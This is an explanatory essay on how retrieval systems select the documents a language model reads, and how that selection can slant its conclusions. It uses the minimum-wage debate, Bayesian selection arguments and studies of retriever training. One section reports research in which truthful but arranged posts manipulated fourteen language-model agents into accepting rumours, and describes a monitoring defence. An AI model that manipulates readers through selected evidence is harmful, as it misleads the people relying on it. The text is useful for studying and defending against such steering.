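# How retrieval systems steer what AI models believe and do

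## How a retrieval system decides what a model reads

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and returns a small number that match a query. Search engines have done this for people for decades, and many AI products now do it for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Software finds documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. The documents can supply information the model didn't learn in training, but they also narrow what it works from. For a disputed question, the model may receive ten documents out of a thousand that the software could have supplied, and a different ten might have produced a different answer.

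*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this arrangement its name, usually shortened to RAG. The system combined the facts that a language model called BART had stored in its parameters with a searchable index of Wikipedia. When human evaluators compared 452 pairs of machine-written quiz questions, they judged the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of cases and plain BART more factual in 7.1%. The researchers could also update the facts available to the system by replacing the index, without retraining.

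### From question to answer

Economists have argued for decades about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and accurate documents support more than one answer.

A retrieval system first needs a query. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) describes a query as a representation of what the user needs, "not necessarily very good or very complete". The user or a model may write it; a search agent writes its own queries and then chooses which results to open. The wording of a query limits what the system finds. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) generated matched queries about the same news stories. For a story about an official estimate of the effects of a $10.10 minimum wage, one query asks whether the rise is a fair way to reduce inequality and lift nearly a million people out of poverty,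 while the matching query asks whether it unfairly distributes job losses and eliminates about 500,000 opportunities. A system that sends only one of these queries misses any documents that only the other would have found.

The query then goes to an index, a prepared copy of some collection. Lewis and colleagues used a Wikipedia snapshot from December 2018 and cut every article into chunks of 100 words, 21 million in all. The index contained nothing newer and nothing from outside Wikipedia. Cutting also separates sentences that belong together. For example, one chunk may include a study's estimate of lost jobs, while only the next chunk mentions that the estimate covers just teenagers.

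The retriever, the component that scores documents against the query and returns the best candidates, filters out the most material. During training, the retriever of Lewis and colleagues narrowed 21 million chunks to five or ten in one step, using an approximate search that trades some accuracy for speed. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) documents "blind spots", people and things that off-the-shelf retrievers systematically fail to return.

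Next, a filter may use rules or a classifier to remove duplicates, pages from blocked sites, and text that looks unsafe or poorly written. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* that removing biased documents to balance a collection can also remove knowledge.

Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that examines the query together with each remaining document and reorders the list. (Any component that orders candidates, including the first retriever, is a ranker.) A reranker cannot add a document that the retriever missed, but it can move a retrieved one below the cutoff. There is always a cutoff because a model's input has limited room and longer inputs cost more. The model sees only the few documents above the cutoff, in ranked order, and these form the shown set.

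The last component is the reader model, the language model that answers. It omits most of what it receives and adds material of its own. On one set of questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the answer.

In one version of the 2020 design, the retriever's scores entered the answer directly. The reader processed each document separately, and the system averaged the results:

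p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(document | question) × p(answer | question, document)

Suppose a model would answer "yes, it costs jobs" with probability 0.9 after reading an op-ed and 0.4 after reading a research summary. If the retriever gives the op-ed a weight of 0.7 and the summary 0.3, the probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. With the weights swapped, it is 0.55. Most current systems put all the documents into one prompt without explicit weights, but the ranker still controls which documents are included.

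### Keyword scores and vector scores

BM25, the standard keyword score, adds up a contribution from each query word that a document contains. In the form that Robertson and Zaragoza give, one word contributes

w × tf / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl) + tf)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, dl is the document's length and avdl the average length in the collection. The weight w is higher for rarer words. The constant k₁ controls how fast repetition stops paying, and b how strongly length counts against a document. Values of 1.2 to 2 for k₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for b usually work reasonably well.

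Suppose the query is "wage jobs", with a weight of 2 for "wage" and 3 for "jobs". Let k₁ be 1.5 and every document be of average length, so that length doesn't affect the scores. An op-ed uses "wage" six times and "jobs" three times, so it scores 2 × 6/7.5 + 3 × 3/4.5, which is 3.6. A research summary also uses "wage" six times but uses "employment" instead of "jobs", so it scores only 1.6. A third article describes how a higher "pay floor" affected poor families and contains neither query word. A BM25 system never computes a score for it, and skipping such documents is part of what makes keyword search fast.

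Dense retrieval compares meanings instead of words. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine similarity of the query vector q and the document vector d, which is q · d / (|q| |d|). It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Lewis and colleagues used the product q · d alone, which gives the same result for vectors of length 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The query is (0.6, 0.8), the research summary is (0.8, 0.6), the op-ed is (0, 1) and the pay-floor article is (1, 0).

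| Document | BM25 score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Op-ed ("jobs") | 3.6 | 0.80 |
| Research summary ("employment") | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| Article on the "pay floor" | not scored | 0.60 |

If there is room for only one document, keyword scoring selects the op-ed and dense retrieval selects the research summary. If there is room for two, both methods select those two documents, in opposite orders, and leave out the pay-floor article. Rewording the query so that its vector becomes (0.96, 0.28) puts the pay-floor article first, with a score of 0.96, and lowers the op-ed's score to 0.28.

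Neither formula has a term for the balance of the set. Robertson and Zaragoza state their assumption that relevance belongs to a single document and that a judge can assess it without looking at the others. They call this assumption "at the least arguable". If ten near-copies of the op-ed each outscore the research summary, the copies fill the set shown to the model.

### Slanted compared with what?

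Suppose six of the ten documents in the shown set report that minimum wage rises cost jobs. Tang and colleagues measure the political lean of a result list as the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the length of the list. Applying the same formula to documents that do and don't report job losses gives (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. A score of zero would mean equal numbers, but an even split isn't necessarily correct. Slant is a systematic difference between the shown set, or the answer, and a stated reference, so choosing a different reference can reverse the result.

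One natural reference is the candidate pool, meaning all the documents the system could have shown. Here we can take the pool to be the published American research. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) gathered 70 papers published since 1992 and asked most of their authors for their preferred estimates. Of those estimates, 79.2% were negative, meaning that employment fell, but only 53.8% were both negative and statistically significant at the 10% level. Six in ten understates job loss compared with the first figure and slightly overstates it compared with the second.

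The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* summarises much the same literature in nearly the opposite way. It measures the change in jobs relative to how much wages actually rose. For studies published since 2010 the median is −0.04, so a 10% rise in pay goes with 0.4% fewer jobs. Compared with that summary, the set of six documents shown to the model looks badly skewed if they report heavy losses. The two reviews disagree less than their headlines suggest, because a small negative estimate counts as "negative" in one and as "little or no job loss" in the other. Both reviews come from participants in the debate, since Neumark or Shirley wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 70 papers and the institute's article argues for higher minimum wages.

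Expert opinion gives another answer. In 2015 a University of Chicago panel considered whether a gradual rise to $15 by 2020 would leave the employment rate of low-wage workers "substantially lower". Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage* reports that 26% of the economists agreed and 38% were uncertain, which makes about six in ten appear to lean towards expecting job loss. The word "substantially" matters a great deal. Richard Schmalensee wrote in a comment that the Kent A. Clark Center published with the poll, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." The answer also depends on the poll's date. In a poll from the late 1940s, 90% of economists expected a higher minimum to raise unemployment among the workers it covers.

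In Napolitan News Service's *Voters Disagree on Whether Minimum Wage Hike Reduces Jobs* (2026), 42% of registered voters think a rise reduces jobs, 34% disagree and 25% are unsure. Six in ten of the documents shown to the model expect fewer jobs, which is well above 42% but close to the 55% among voters who gave an opinion. However, a share of documents is a different kind of quantity from a share of people, and comparing them assumes that an answer should reflect public opinion.

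### Where slant enters

Slant can come from the corpus (the indexed documents), the query, the ranker or the reader model. Tang and colleagues separated the effect of the corpus from that of the query. They kept only news stories for which their corpus held equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, about 17,000 articles in all, and searched those articles with matched left- and right-leaning queries. Any slant shared by both sets of results reflects the corpus, while a difference between them comes from how the retriever responds to the query's wording. Every retriever they tested returned articles that leaned somewhat towards the query's side.

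Kim and colleagues measured the parts of a RAG system one at a time, on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). One of their test items offers two statements about the minimum wage, one that a rise improves living standards and one that it destroys jobs, and the model picks one. Across all the political items, the model Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.85 with no documents. The top documents that the retriever chose scored −0.43. Together the two scored −0.50. The team's model of the whole is

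R = s × E + L + ε

where R is the bias of the system's answers, E that of the retrieved documents, L that of the language model alone, and s the model's sensitivity to what it receives. The remainder, ε, covers such things as the quality and relevance of the documents. It is not small here. With any positive s, liberal documents should have pushed the model below −0.85, yet its answers moved towards the centre. Adding up the slants of the parts is therefore a poor way to predict the slant of the whole.

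Each of these slants can also be emergent or imposed. Emergent slant results from an objective, training data or feedback, without anyone intending it. For example, BM25 ranked the op-ed above the research summary because the op-ed used the searcher's word and the summary used a synonym. Imposed slant is deliberate, as when the owner of a search service demotes think tanks on one political side. The documents shown to the model may look the same in both cases.

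### How many selections are possible

A ranker that picks 10 documents from a pool of 1,000 can produce 1,000!/(10! × 990!) different sets, or about 2.6 × 10²³. Specifying one of these sets takes about 78 bits, or 78 yes-or-no choices. Specifying both the set and its order takes about 100 bits.

These numbers limit how many different messages a selection could carry, but they don't measure its influence. A great many of the sets would lead to the same answer about the minimum wage, and a yes-or-no answer can reflect at most one of the 78 bits. But replacing a single document might reverse that answer.

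A retriever may also be unable to return some sets of documents, whatever the query. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for retrievers that turn each text into one vector. Each set needs its own query vector, query vectors for different sets must lie a minimum distance apart, and only a limited number fit into the space at that spacing. Returning any 10 of 1,000 documents with a clear gap in score (0.2 on the cosine scale) requires vectors of at least 23 numbers. Real embeddings have far more, so the limit does not prevent this. But returning any 1,000 of ten million documents would require at least 4,257 numbers, and the largest embeddings in research use have 4,096.

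Later work suggests that training limits retrievers in practice more than embedding length does. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) shows that the length needed for the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) finds that trained retrievers often perform far below what their document vectors would allow. Adding a filter or reranker, or changing the retriever, can produce sets of documents that one retriever alone would never return.

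### What counts as steering

Steering is a change in a reader's beliefs or actions that results from a change in the selection rule, the whole process that chooses what to show the reader from a pool of candidates. A change counts as steering regardless of intent or accuracy, so a better retriever that moves a model from a wrong answer to a right one also steers it.

A researcher can test for steering, as defined here, by keeping the user's question, the pool of 1,000 documents, the prompt, the reader model and the number of documents fixed while changing the selection rule. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, the researcher runs the question many times under each rule and compares how often the model concludes that jobs fall. A difference larger than the ordinary variation between runs is steering. If the collection or the user's wording also changed, the researcher couldn't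 attribute the difference to selection.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test. They fine-tuned 20 versions of one small retriever to favour different sides to different degrees, then connected each to six language models, keeping the document collection the same. The slant of the answers rose linearly with the slant of the retriever. On politics, the slope was shallow and varied between models, with Google's Gemma models shifting least. Even so, a retriever with 109 million parameters could cancel the political slant of a language model with 405 billion. The researchers had created these slants deliberately, and each model received only one document per question. Comparing two ordinary retrievers in the same way would show how much unintended slant affects the answers.

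## How a selection of true documents can produce a false belief

A model can read only accurate documents and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that raising the minimum wage does not generally reduce employment. Studies of particular cities and industries would still differ, through chance and local conditions, and some careful ones would find that employment fell. A model that receives only those studies gets a misleading picture of the overall effect, even though each study is accurate.

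Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, locates the error. In terms of odds it is

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(shown set | claim true, selection rule) / P(shown set | claim false, selection rule)

The fraction compares the probability that the selection rule would produce this set of documents if the claim were true with the probability that it would if the claim were false. Selection neglect means ignoring the rule and treating the documents as a random sample.

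### Five supporting documents

Suppose each document in the pool supports the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. The reader starts out giving the claim a 50% chance of being true. If five documents drawn at random all support the claim, each multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

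Now suppose a ranker shows five supporting documents whenever it can find them. In a pool of 1,000, about 600 documents support the claim if it is true and about 400 if it is false. The ranker finds five in either case, so both probabilities in the fraction are practically 1. The belief should therefore stay at 50%, even if the five documents are word for word the same as in the random draw.

Supporting documents are stronger evidence for a claim when they were harder to find. If the pool is small, the ranker might have failed to find five, so finding them is some evidence for the claim.

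| Documents in the pool | Chance of at least five supporting, if the claim is true | Same chance, if the claim is false | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 1% | 88% |
| 10 | 83% | 37% | 69% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 95% | 51% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |

A language model usually gets the documents without the size of the pool, so it can't tell which row applies.

### A ranker that only leans

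Real rankers rarely show one side exclusively. Let the ranker instead be w times as likely to pick any given supporting document as any given opposing one. If the claim is false, supporting documents make up this share of what the reader sees:

0.4w / (0.4w + 0.6)

When w = 1, supporting documents make up 40% of the selection, as they do in the pool. Their share reaches half at w = 1.5, and above that they are the majority even though the claim is false. A reader that ignores selection then becomes more confident in the false claim as it reads more documents.

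At w = 2 the share is 57%. A reader who ignores selection multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each supporting document and divides them by 1.5 for each opposing one. A reader who knows that w is 2 expects supporting documents to make up 75% of the shown set if the claim is true and 57% if it is false, so each one multiplies the odds by only 1.31. An opposing document multiplies the odds by 0.58, a bigger change than the first reader makes, because it was shown despite a ranker that favours supporting documents. The table gives both readers' beliefs in the false claim when the documents arrive in the expected proportions.

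| Documents read | Belief if the reader ignores selection | Belief if the reader knows w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 41% |
| 20 | 76% | 18% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.05% |

Both readers have the same documents, and the one who knows the ranker's rule can still recover the information in them despite the slant. With a weaker slant, such as w = 1.2, the shown set still contains more opposing than supporting documents, so even the naive reader approaches the truth, though more slowly than from a random sample.

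The example assumes the documents are independent. If some of those shown are near-copies of one study, the naive reader makes another mistake by counting each separately, and would be overconfident even with w = 1.

### Disclosure by an interested party

Economists have mostly studied evidence selected by people with something to gain, such as sellers. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

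Concealment fails completely if the buyer can detect that something is missing. Suppose products are rated from 1 to 10, sellers can prove their ratings, and those with products rated 5 or below stay silent. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's product to be about a 3, so sellers of 4s and 5s would do better to reveal their ratings. Once they do, the average rating in the silent group falls and the next-best sellers have reason to reveal theirs, until buyers take silence to mean a rating of 1. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the seller discloses everything relevant to the purchase, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller withholds.

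His second model is closer to a ranker with a cutoff. The buyer can take in only k of the N observations. In Milgrom's equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every hidden observation is no better than the worst of those shown. Similarly, a reader who gets the ten studies most favourable to the job-loss claim out of 1,000 on the minimum wage should check the tenth closely, because if it shows only a tiny effect, the other 990 must show no more than that.

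Evidence can also be selective when no one is trying to persuade. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) studies managers who interview candidates one at a time and stop once someone is good enough. Their records contain runs of weak candidates but hardly any runs of strong ones. The paper proves that managers with a correct model of the process still learn the applicants' true quality from these records. Managers who commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a good candidate to be "due" after a bad one, become too pessimistic. They too would learn the truth if they could see the candidates they never interviewed. A search agent that stops as soon as its results look satisfactory would censor its own evidence in a similar way.

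### Persuading a reader who knows the rule

A reader who knows the rule for selecting documents won't be systematically misled, but whoever chooses the rule can still benefit from that choice. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this under the name Bayesian persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes the model, in which a sender publicly commits to a rule for producing signals before anyone knows the facts. The receiver sees the signal, updates her beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule and takes whatever action is best for her.

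Suppose an official will oppose a minimum wage rise if she thinks heavy job losses are at least 50% likely, and that she starts at 40%. An adviser wants her to oppose it. With no evidence she never does. If the adviser's search always reveals the truth, she opposes the rise 40% of the time. But the adviser can commit to a search that always turns up alarming studies if heavy losses are coming and turns them up two-thirds of the time if they aren't. Seeing alarming studies, the official calculates

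0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5

and opposes the rise. Alarming studies arrive 80% of the time, so the adviser has doubled the success rate without deceiving her about anything.

The official's beliefs are right on average. She ends at 50% in four cases out of five and at 0% in the fifth, which averages to the 40% she started with. This is true under every possible rule, so the sender can only choose how to spread the beliefs around the average. A graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief shows whether spreading them helps. Here the payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from there up. A straight line from the point at 0% to the point at 50% passes through 0.8 at a belief of 40%, while the adviser gets a payoff of 0 from saying nothing. The sender can gain whenever a line between two points on the graph passes above the payoff at the starting belief. If the official had started at 60%,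 she would already oppose the rise, and the adviser would have nothing to gain.

### What fails when the rule is unknown

Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender commits to a selection rule in advance. A ranker fits this well because its software fixes the rule before a query arrives. However, the model reading the results is seldom given the rule, and then its beliefs need not be right on average. If the official believed that the adviser's search always revealed the truth, she would be certain of heavy losses whenever she saw alarming studies. On average, she would put the probability of heavy losses at 80%, although the true probability is 40%.

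Milgrom's results depend on the buyer knowing two things that a model reading ranked documents usually doesn't. The buyer knows what the salesman wants him to believe, and so which way to correct. A model reading about the minimum wage can't assume that its ranker favours studies that found job losses, or studies that found none. The ranker's bias may even change with the question, since the retrievers that Tang and colleagues tested tended to favour whichever side the query took. The buyer also knows N, the number of pieces of information the salesman has. Milgrom pointed out that his first model in effect lets the buyer verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying concealment by making N unknown to the buyer, but didn't pursue it.

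Full disclosure also depends on the seller losing sales by withholding information. A relevance score doesn't change when a reader becomes suspicious, so scepticism alone won't retrieve the missing documents.

A gap in the documents shown is also hard to interpret, because the missing document may not exist. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* deals with a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. In equilibrium the seller always withholds something. If he announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, buyers can't distinguish his silence from an inconclusive test. If half of products are good and 80% of tests are conclusive, a product whose seller stays silent has a one-in-six chance of being good. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would have put that chance at zero.

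In the earlier example, a reader that doesn't know the ranker's rule could explain in two ways why 60% of the documents support the claim. The claim may be true and the ranker neutral (w = 1), or the claim may be false and the ranker biased toward supporting documents (w = 2.25), since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) is also 60%. A reader that starts at 50% and considers the two values of w equally likely should still be at 50% after reading thousands of documents in this proportion. To tell the two explanations apart, it needs information about the rule or a sample of documents that reached it some other way.

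### How people handle selected evidence

People often fail to account for how information was selected, even when they know the selection rule. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants in Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if needed to bring the total revealed to three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

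In one round the first number was 150, and participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers stayed hidden. Both had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70 and the best estimate of the average was 110. The four visible numbers alone average 130. A control group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones, so it had the same information without having to infer it. The control group's median answer was 110, while the median of the 74 people who saw the selected numbers was 120.

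Enke put every answer on a scale from 0, for the correct estimate, to 1, for the average of the visible numbers. Across eight rounds, the group shown selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. These scores are averages across participants who responded differently. Only about half used a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected fully for selection or ignored the hidden numbers altogether. Practice with feedback on six earlier rounds didn't reduce the tendency to ignore the hidden numbers.

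Enke concluded that for many participants the hidden numbers never came to mind. Arithmetic explains little of the error, since almost 80% of participants answered correctly when asked directly for the average of numbers known to be above or below 100. In another version, the computer chose the visible numbers at random, which removed the selection problem, but many people still averaged what they saw and forgot the rest. Participants also neglected the hidden numbers less when the visible ones were simpler to add up, even though the hidden ones were equally easy to infer.

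A one-line hint to "also pay attention" to the balls not shown cut median neglect from 0.5 to 0.1 and average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, so some people still couldn't make the correction. Unlike someone reading search results, these participants knew the exact rule and how many numbers were missing.

The error also appears in a setting closer to ordinary life. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learn from others' outcomes. The neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, plausibly because skilled investors avoid bad projects and their results therefore make projects in general look better than they are.

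### Tests of language models

Direct tests of language models are scarce. Most available studies test related questions, such as how models respond to missing or unreliable evidence. A good direct test would give a model the same documents twice, telling it once that they are a random sample and once what rule selected them, and compare its conclusions. Enke's experiment could be adapted for this with few changes.

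Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, questions with supporting passages, then removed about half the sentences from the passages. On school mathematics problems, where the passage was a worked solution, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97% to 77%, but its stated confidence fell only from 99% to 96%. On science questions, its accuracy fell from 92% to 82% and its confidence from 99% to 95%. The models' confidence fell far less than it should have. However, the researchers didn't choose which sentences to remove in order to favour one side, and they didn't tell the models that anything was missing, so the results are only indirect evidence about slanted documents.

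The results on reliability are mixed. Both models stated higher confidence when a passage cited a reputable source than when it cited an anonymous post, so they took some account of where information came from. They also coped well when the researchers added sentences that contradicted part of a correct passage, with GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions barely changing. They did worse with explanations that reached the right answer through guesswork or vague memory. These passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions from 73% to 88%, which means the model was adopting answers without sound support. But all those answers were correct, so trusting them could not lower a model's score.

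Theory gives some reason to expect selection neglect. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) borrow an idea from research on people to argue that language models accurately track the patterns in a sample but rely on it without checking how it came about. They consider some consequences well documented, including the undue influence of repeated information, and others predictions that still need testing. Their stronger claim, that neural networks lack any means of monitoring their sources, is hard to reconcile with the response to source credibility that Kim, Kim and Thorne measured.

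Cheng and You used language models as senders and receivers in debates over disputed claims, with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the receiver. Forty-five people reviewed 149 transcripts and found that the receiver's opinion generally moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. In the formal set-up, though, the receiver gets the sender's message without a description of the sender's rule, which the theory's rational receiver would use to discount the message.

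### True fragments, unsupported conclusions

In the wage example, a reader gives too much weight to documents that do bear on the claim. A reader can also infer a connection that none of the documents contains. The largest experiment on true but arranged evidence, reported in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), concerns this second mistake. In the paper's airport example, posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers may suggest that the airport has closed, but they don't establish it.

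One study used 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter, including the 2014 Sydney café siege and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, the researchers arranged posts that were consistent with the factual record and never stated the rumour as fact. Fourteen language models read the posts, reported their own conclusions and then judged whether the posts supported the rumour. Twelve accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. In the Sydney case, for example, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages, and a model concluded there were 13 hostages.

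In a smaller test with 158 of the rumours, three open models accepted between 57% and 89% after reading the posts, but at most 6% when given the same instructions without the posts, so prior belief doesn't explain the result. Asking models to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3 and 7 percentage points in the two small models that Hu and colleagues tested this way. Acceptance remained above half when another model reviewed the posts and the first models' reports.

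The two exceptions were Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 42%, and the small Qwen2.5-3B, at 55%. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger models accepted less in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, where the rate fell from 86% for the smallest model to 66% for the largest, but accepted more in the Qwen2.5 family. None of the fourteen models is among the strongest of late 2026, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

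The rumours included unverified claims, which may be true, as well as claims known to be false. The acceptance rates therefore measure unjustified belief, and the share of false beliefs is lower. The models also had to answer "true" or "false" and couldn't say that the posts left the matter open, which probably led them to accept some doubtful claims.

Acceptance depended heavily on how the researchers wrote and ordered the posts. On the rumours about the 2015 Charlie Hebdo attack, their full procedure reached 77% acceptance. Without the step that arranged posts into a sequence, acceptance was 70%, and a simple version that did everything at once reached only 27%. These versions also differed in their instructions and in the amount of computation, so the gaps don't precisely measure the effects of writing or ordering. Order also matters in ordinary search results, but a ranker doesn't rewrite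 the documents it returns.

Selecting fragments to favour a claim had little consistent effect on how widely a model's reactions to the separate fragments varied. The researchers tested this in artificial worlds where they knew every fact, by checking whether the variation could distinguish these fragments from ones chosen at random. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores were between 0.52 and 0.62 when the fragments were short statements and between 0.44 and 0.57 when the system had turned them into narratives. Comparing complete narratives with short random fragments gave 0.90 or more. These scores measure variation in reactions, not acceptance, so they don't show that selection has no effect on belief. When Kim, Springer and colleagues changed only the slant of the retriever, the answers did change.

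Hu and colleagues measured the influence of single posts more directly, by deleting them. For each of six models, they found the post that most increased belief when the model read it alone. Deleting that post changed the model's verdict from true to false in 15.5% of cases on average, compared with 4.8% for deleting a random post. But adding the same post to ordinary reports of the event didn't consistently increase belief in the rumour. A post's influence depended on what the model read with it, so scoring documents one at a time can miss effects that documents have only in combination.

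A warning helped the models somewhat, as the hint had helped Enke's participants. A monitoring program checked whether any single post directly established the claim, and warned the model if a set of posts promoted the claim but none established it. The model could now also answer "uncertain". Across rumours and accurate claims together, the share of correct decisions rose by 6 to 29 percentage points in four models. Part of the gain may come from following an instruction rather than weighing the evidence better, because the warning told the models to choose "uncertain" over "true" in such cases. The program also checked each post separately. It found no supporting post for most of the accurate claims, and it can't detect a conclusion that several documents establish only together.

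## In what sense a ranker is an optimizer

The salesman in Milgrom's model chooses his evidence to make a sale. A ranker has no desires, but it returns the documents that score highest on some formula, and some developers now train that formula on what the reader does with the documents. How closely a ranker resembles the salesman depends on the formula.

### Three objectives

The simplest ranker is a fixed scorer. For a query q and a pool of documents, it returns

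shown set = the k documents S that maximise Σ s(q, d), summed over d in S

where s is a similarity score such as BM25 or the cosine. This is optimization in a narrow sense. Out of all the possible sets of, say, ten documents, the system finds the one with the highest total, which takes no more than sorting by score. But nothing that happens afterwards affects the score. If a model reads the ten documents and reaches a false conclusion about the minimum wage, the same query will return the same documents tomorrow.

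Developers can also train the scorer on examples of good results, which come from experts' labels or users' clicks. A common method looks for the parameters φ that minimise

loss = −log( exp s_φ(q, d⁺) / Σ exp s_φ(q, d) )

where d⁺ is the labelled or clicked document and the sum covers d⁺ and its competitors. Suppose an op-ed scores 2, a research summary 1 and a third article 0. The fraction is 0.67 for the op-ed and 0.24 for the summary. If an expert labelled the summary as the right result, the loss is 1.41, and training reduces it by raising the summary's score and lowering the other two. If users clicked the op-ed, the same formula would widen the op-ed's lead.

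The reader enters the objective when developers train a ranker on what happens downstream. They then look for the φ that maximises

J(φ) = E[ R(answer) ], where p_φ(S | q) is the probability of showing S and the reader answers from q and S

and R is a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, trained a translation system this way. Ordinary top-k selection won't do, they explain, because it has no selection probability for the reward to raise or lower. During training their retriever therefore draws documents at random, one after another, with higher scores making a document more likely. With the scores above, it could draw the op-ed and then the summary with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. The system translates the same sentence several times. If an attempt beats the group's average, training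 makes the documents drawn in that attempt more likely in future, and if it falls short, less likely.

The single reward at the end depends on many choices by the translator and only a few by the retriever, so it is a noisy signal for training the retriever. Li and colleagues also tried a more direct method, in which they translated with one candidate document at a time and used the one that gave the best translation as d⁺ in the loss above. The loss stays the same, but translation quality, rather than an expert's label, determines d⁺.

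### Training a retriever on a reader's answers

*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this idea. The researchers cut each of 800,000 passages of ordinary text in half. Training then repeated four steps.

1. The retriever used the first half, x, as a query and returned 20 documents from a collection of 36 million. A formula turned their scores into probabilities P(d), which add up to 1.
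2. GPT-3 Curie, a language model, read x with each document in turn. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to the real second half, y, and turned these values into a second distribution, Q(d) = exp(p(y | d, x)/β) / Σ exp(p(y | d, x)/β), with β set to 0.1.
3. They adjusted the retriever to bring P closer to Q, leaving the language model unchanged.
4. Every 3,000 training steps they recomputed the vectors of all the documents, because the retriever that produced them had changed.

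Suppose, to simplify, that y is the single word "yes", answering the question of whether a wage rise reduces employment. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the op-ed and 0.4 after the research summary, the op-ed's share of Q is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁴), or 99.3%. If the original text had been "no", the probabilities would be 0.1 and 0.6, and the summary's share would be 99.3%. The retriever learns to find documents that make the original text easier to predict, whether or not that text was true.

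An untrained retriever improved text prediction by an average of 4.7% across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and training the retriever raised the average improvement to 7.7%. Training mattered less on exam questions, where OpenAI's Codex scored 68.3% alone, 71.4% with the untrained retriever and 71.8% with the trained one.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, adapted the approach to search agents. For each of the agent's queries, their method collects 20 candidate passages, and a large language model rates each one's relevance from 0 to 100. The agent then continues from that point with each passage separately until it reaches a final answer, which counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer. Passages that led to correct answers rank above those that didn't, and relevance breaks ties. The top passage becomes d⁺ only if it led to a correct answer and scored at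 least 60 for relevance. After training the retriever, the researchers retrain the agent with it, collect the new agent's queries and train the retriever again.

After two rounds, the agent answered an average of 45.0% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 41.8% using the REPLUG retriever and 41.7% using E5, an ordinary retriever. A third round brought no further gain. Removing answer correctness from the training signal lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while removing the relevance rating lowered it by 1.7. Much of the benefit therefore came from judging passages individually, even though the system was built around the final answer.

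### What the reward leaves out

The reward in *Agentic-R* measures whether the agent's answer matches the reference answer. It doesn't measure whether the passage is accurate, whether other passages contradict it, or whether the full set of passages is balanced. This matters little on trivia questions, but the minimum wage question has no agreed reference answer. A developer would have to base the reward on something else, such as a grader's opinion, and the retriever would learn to supply documents that lead the agent to answers the grader likes.

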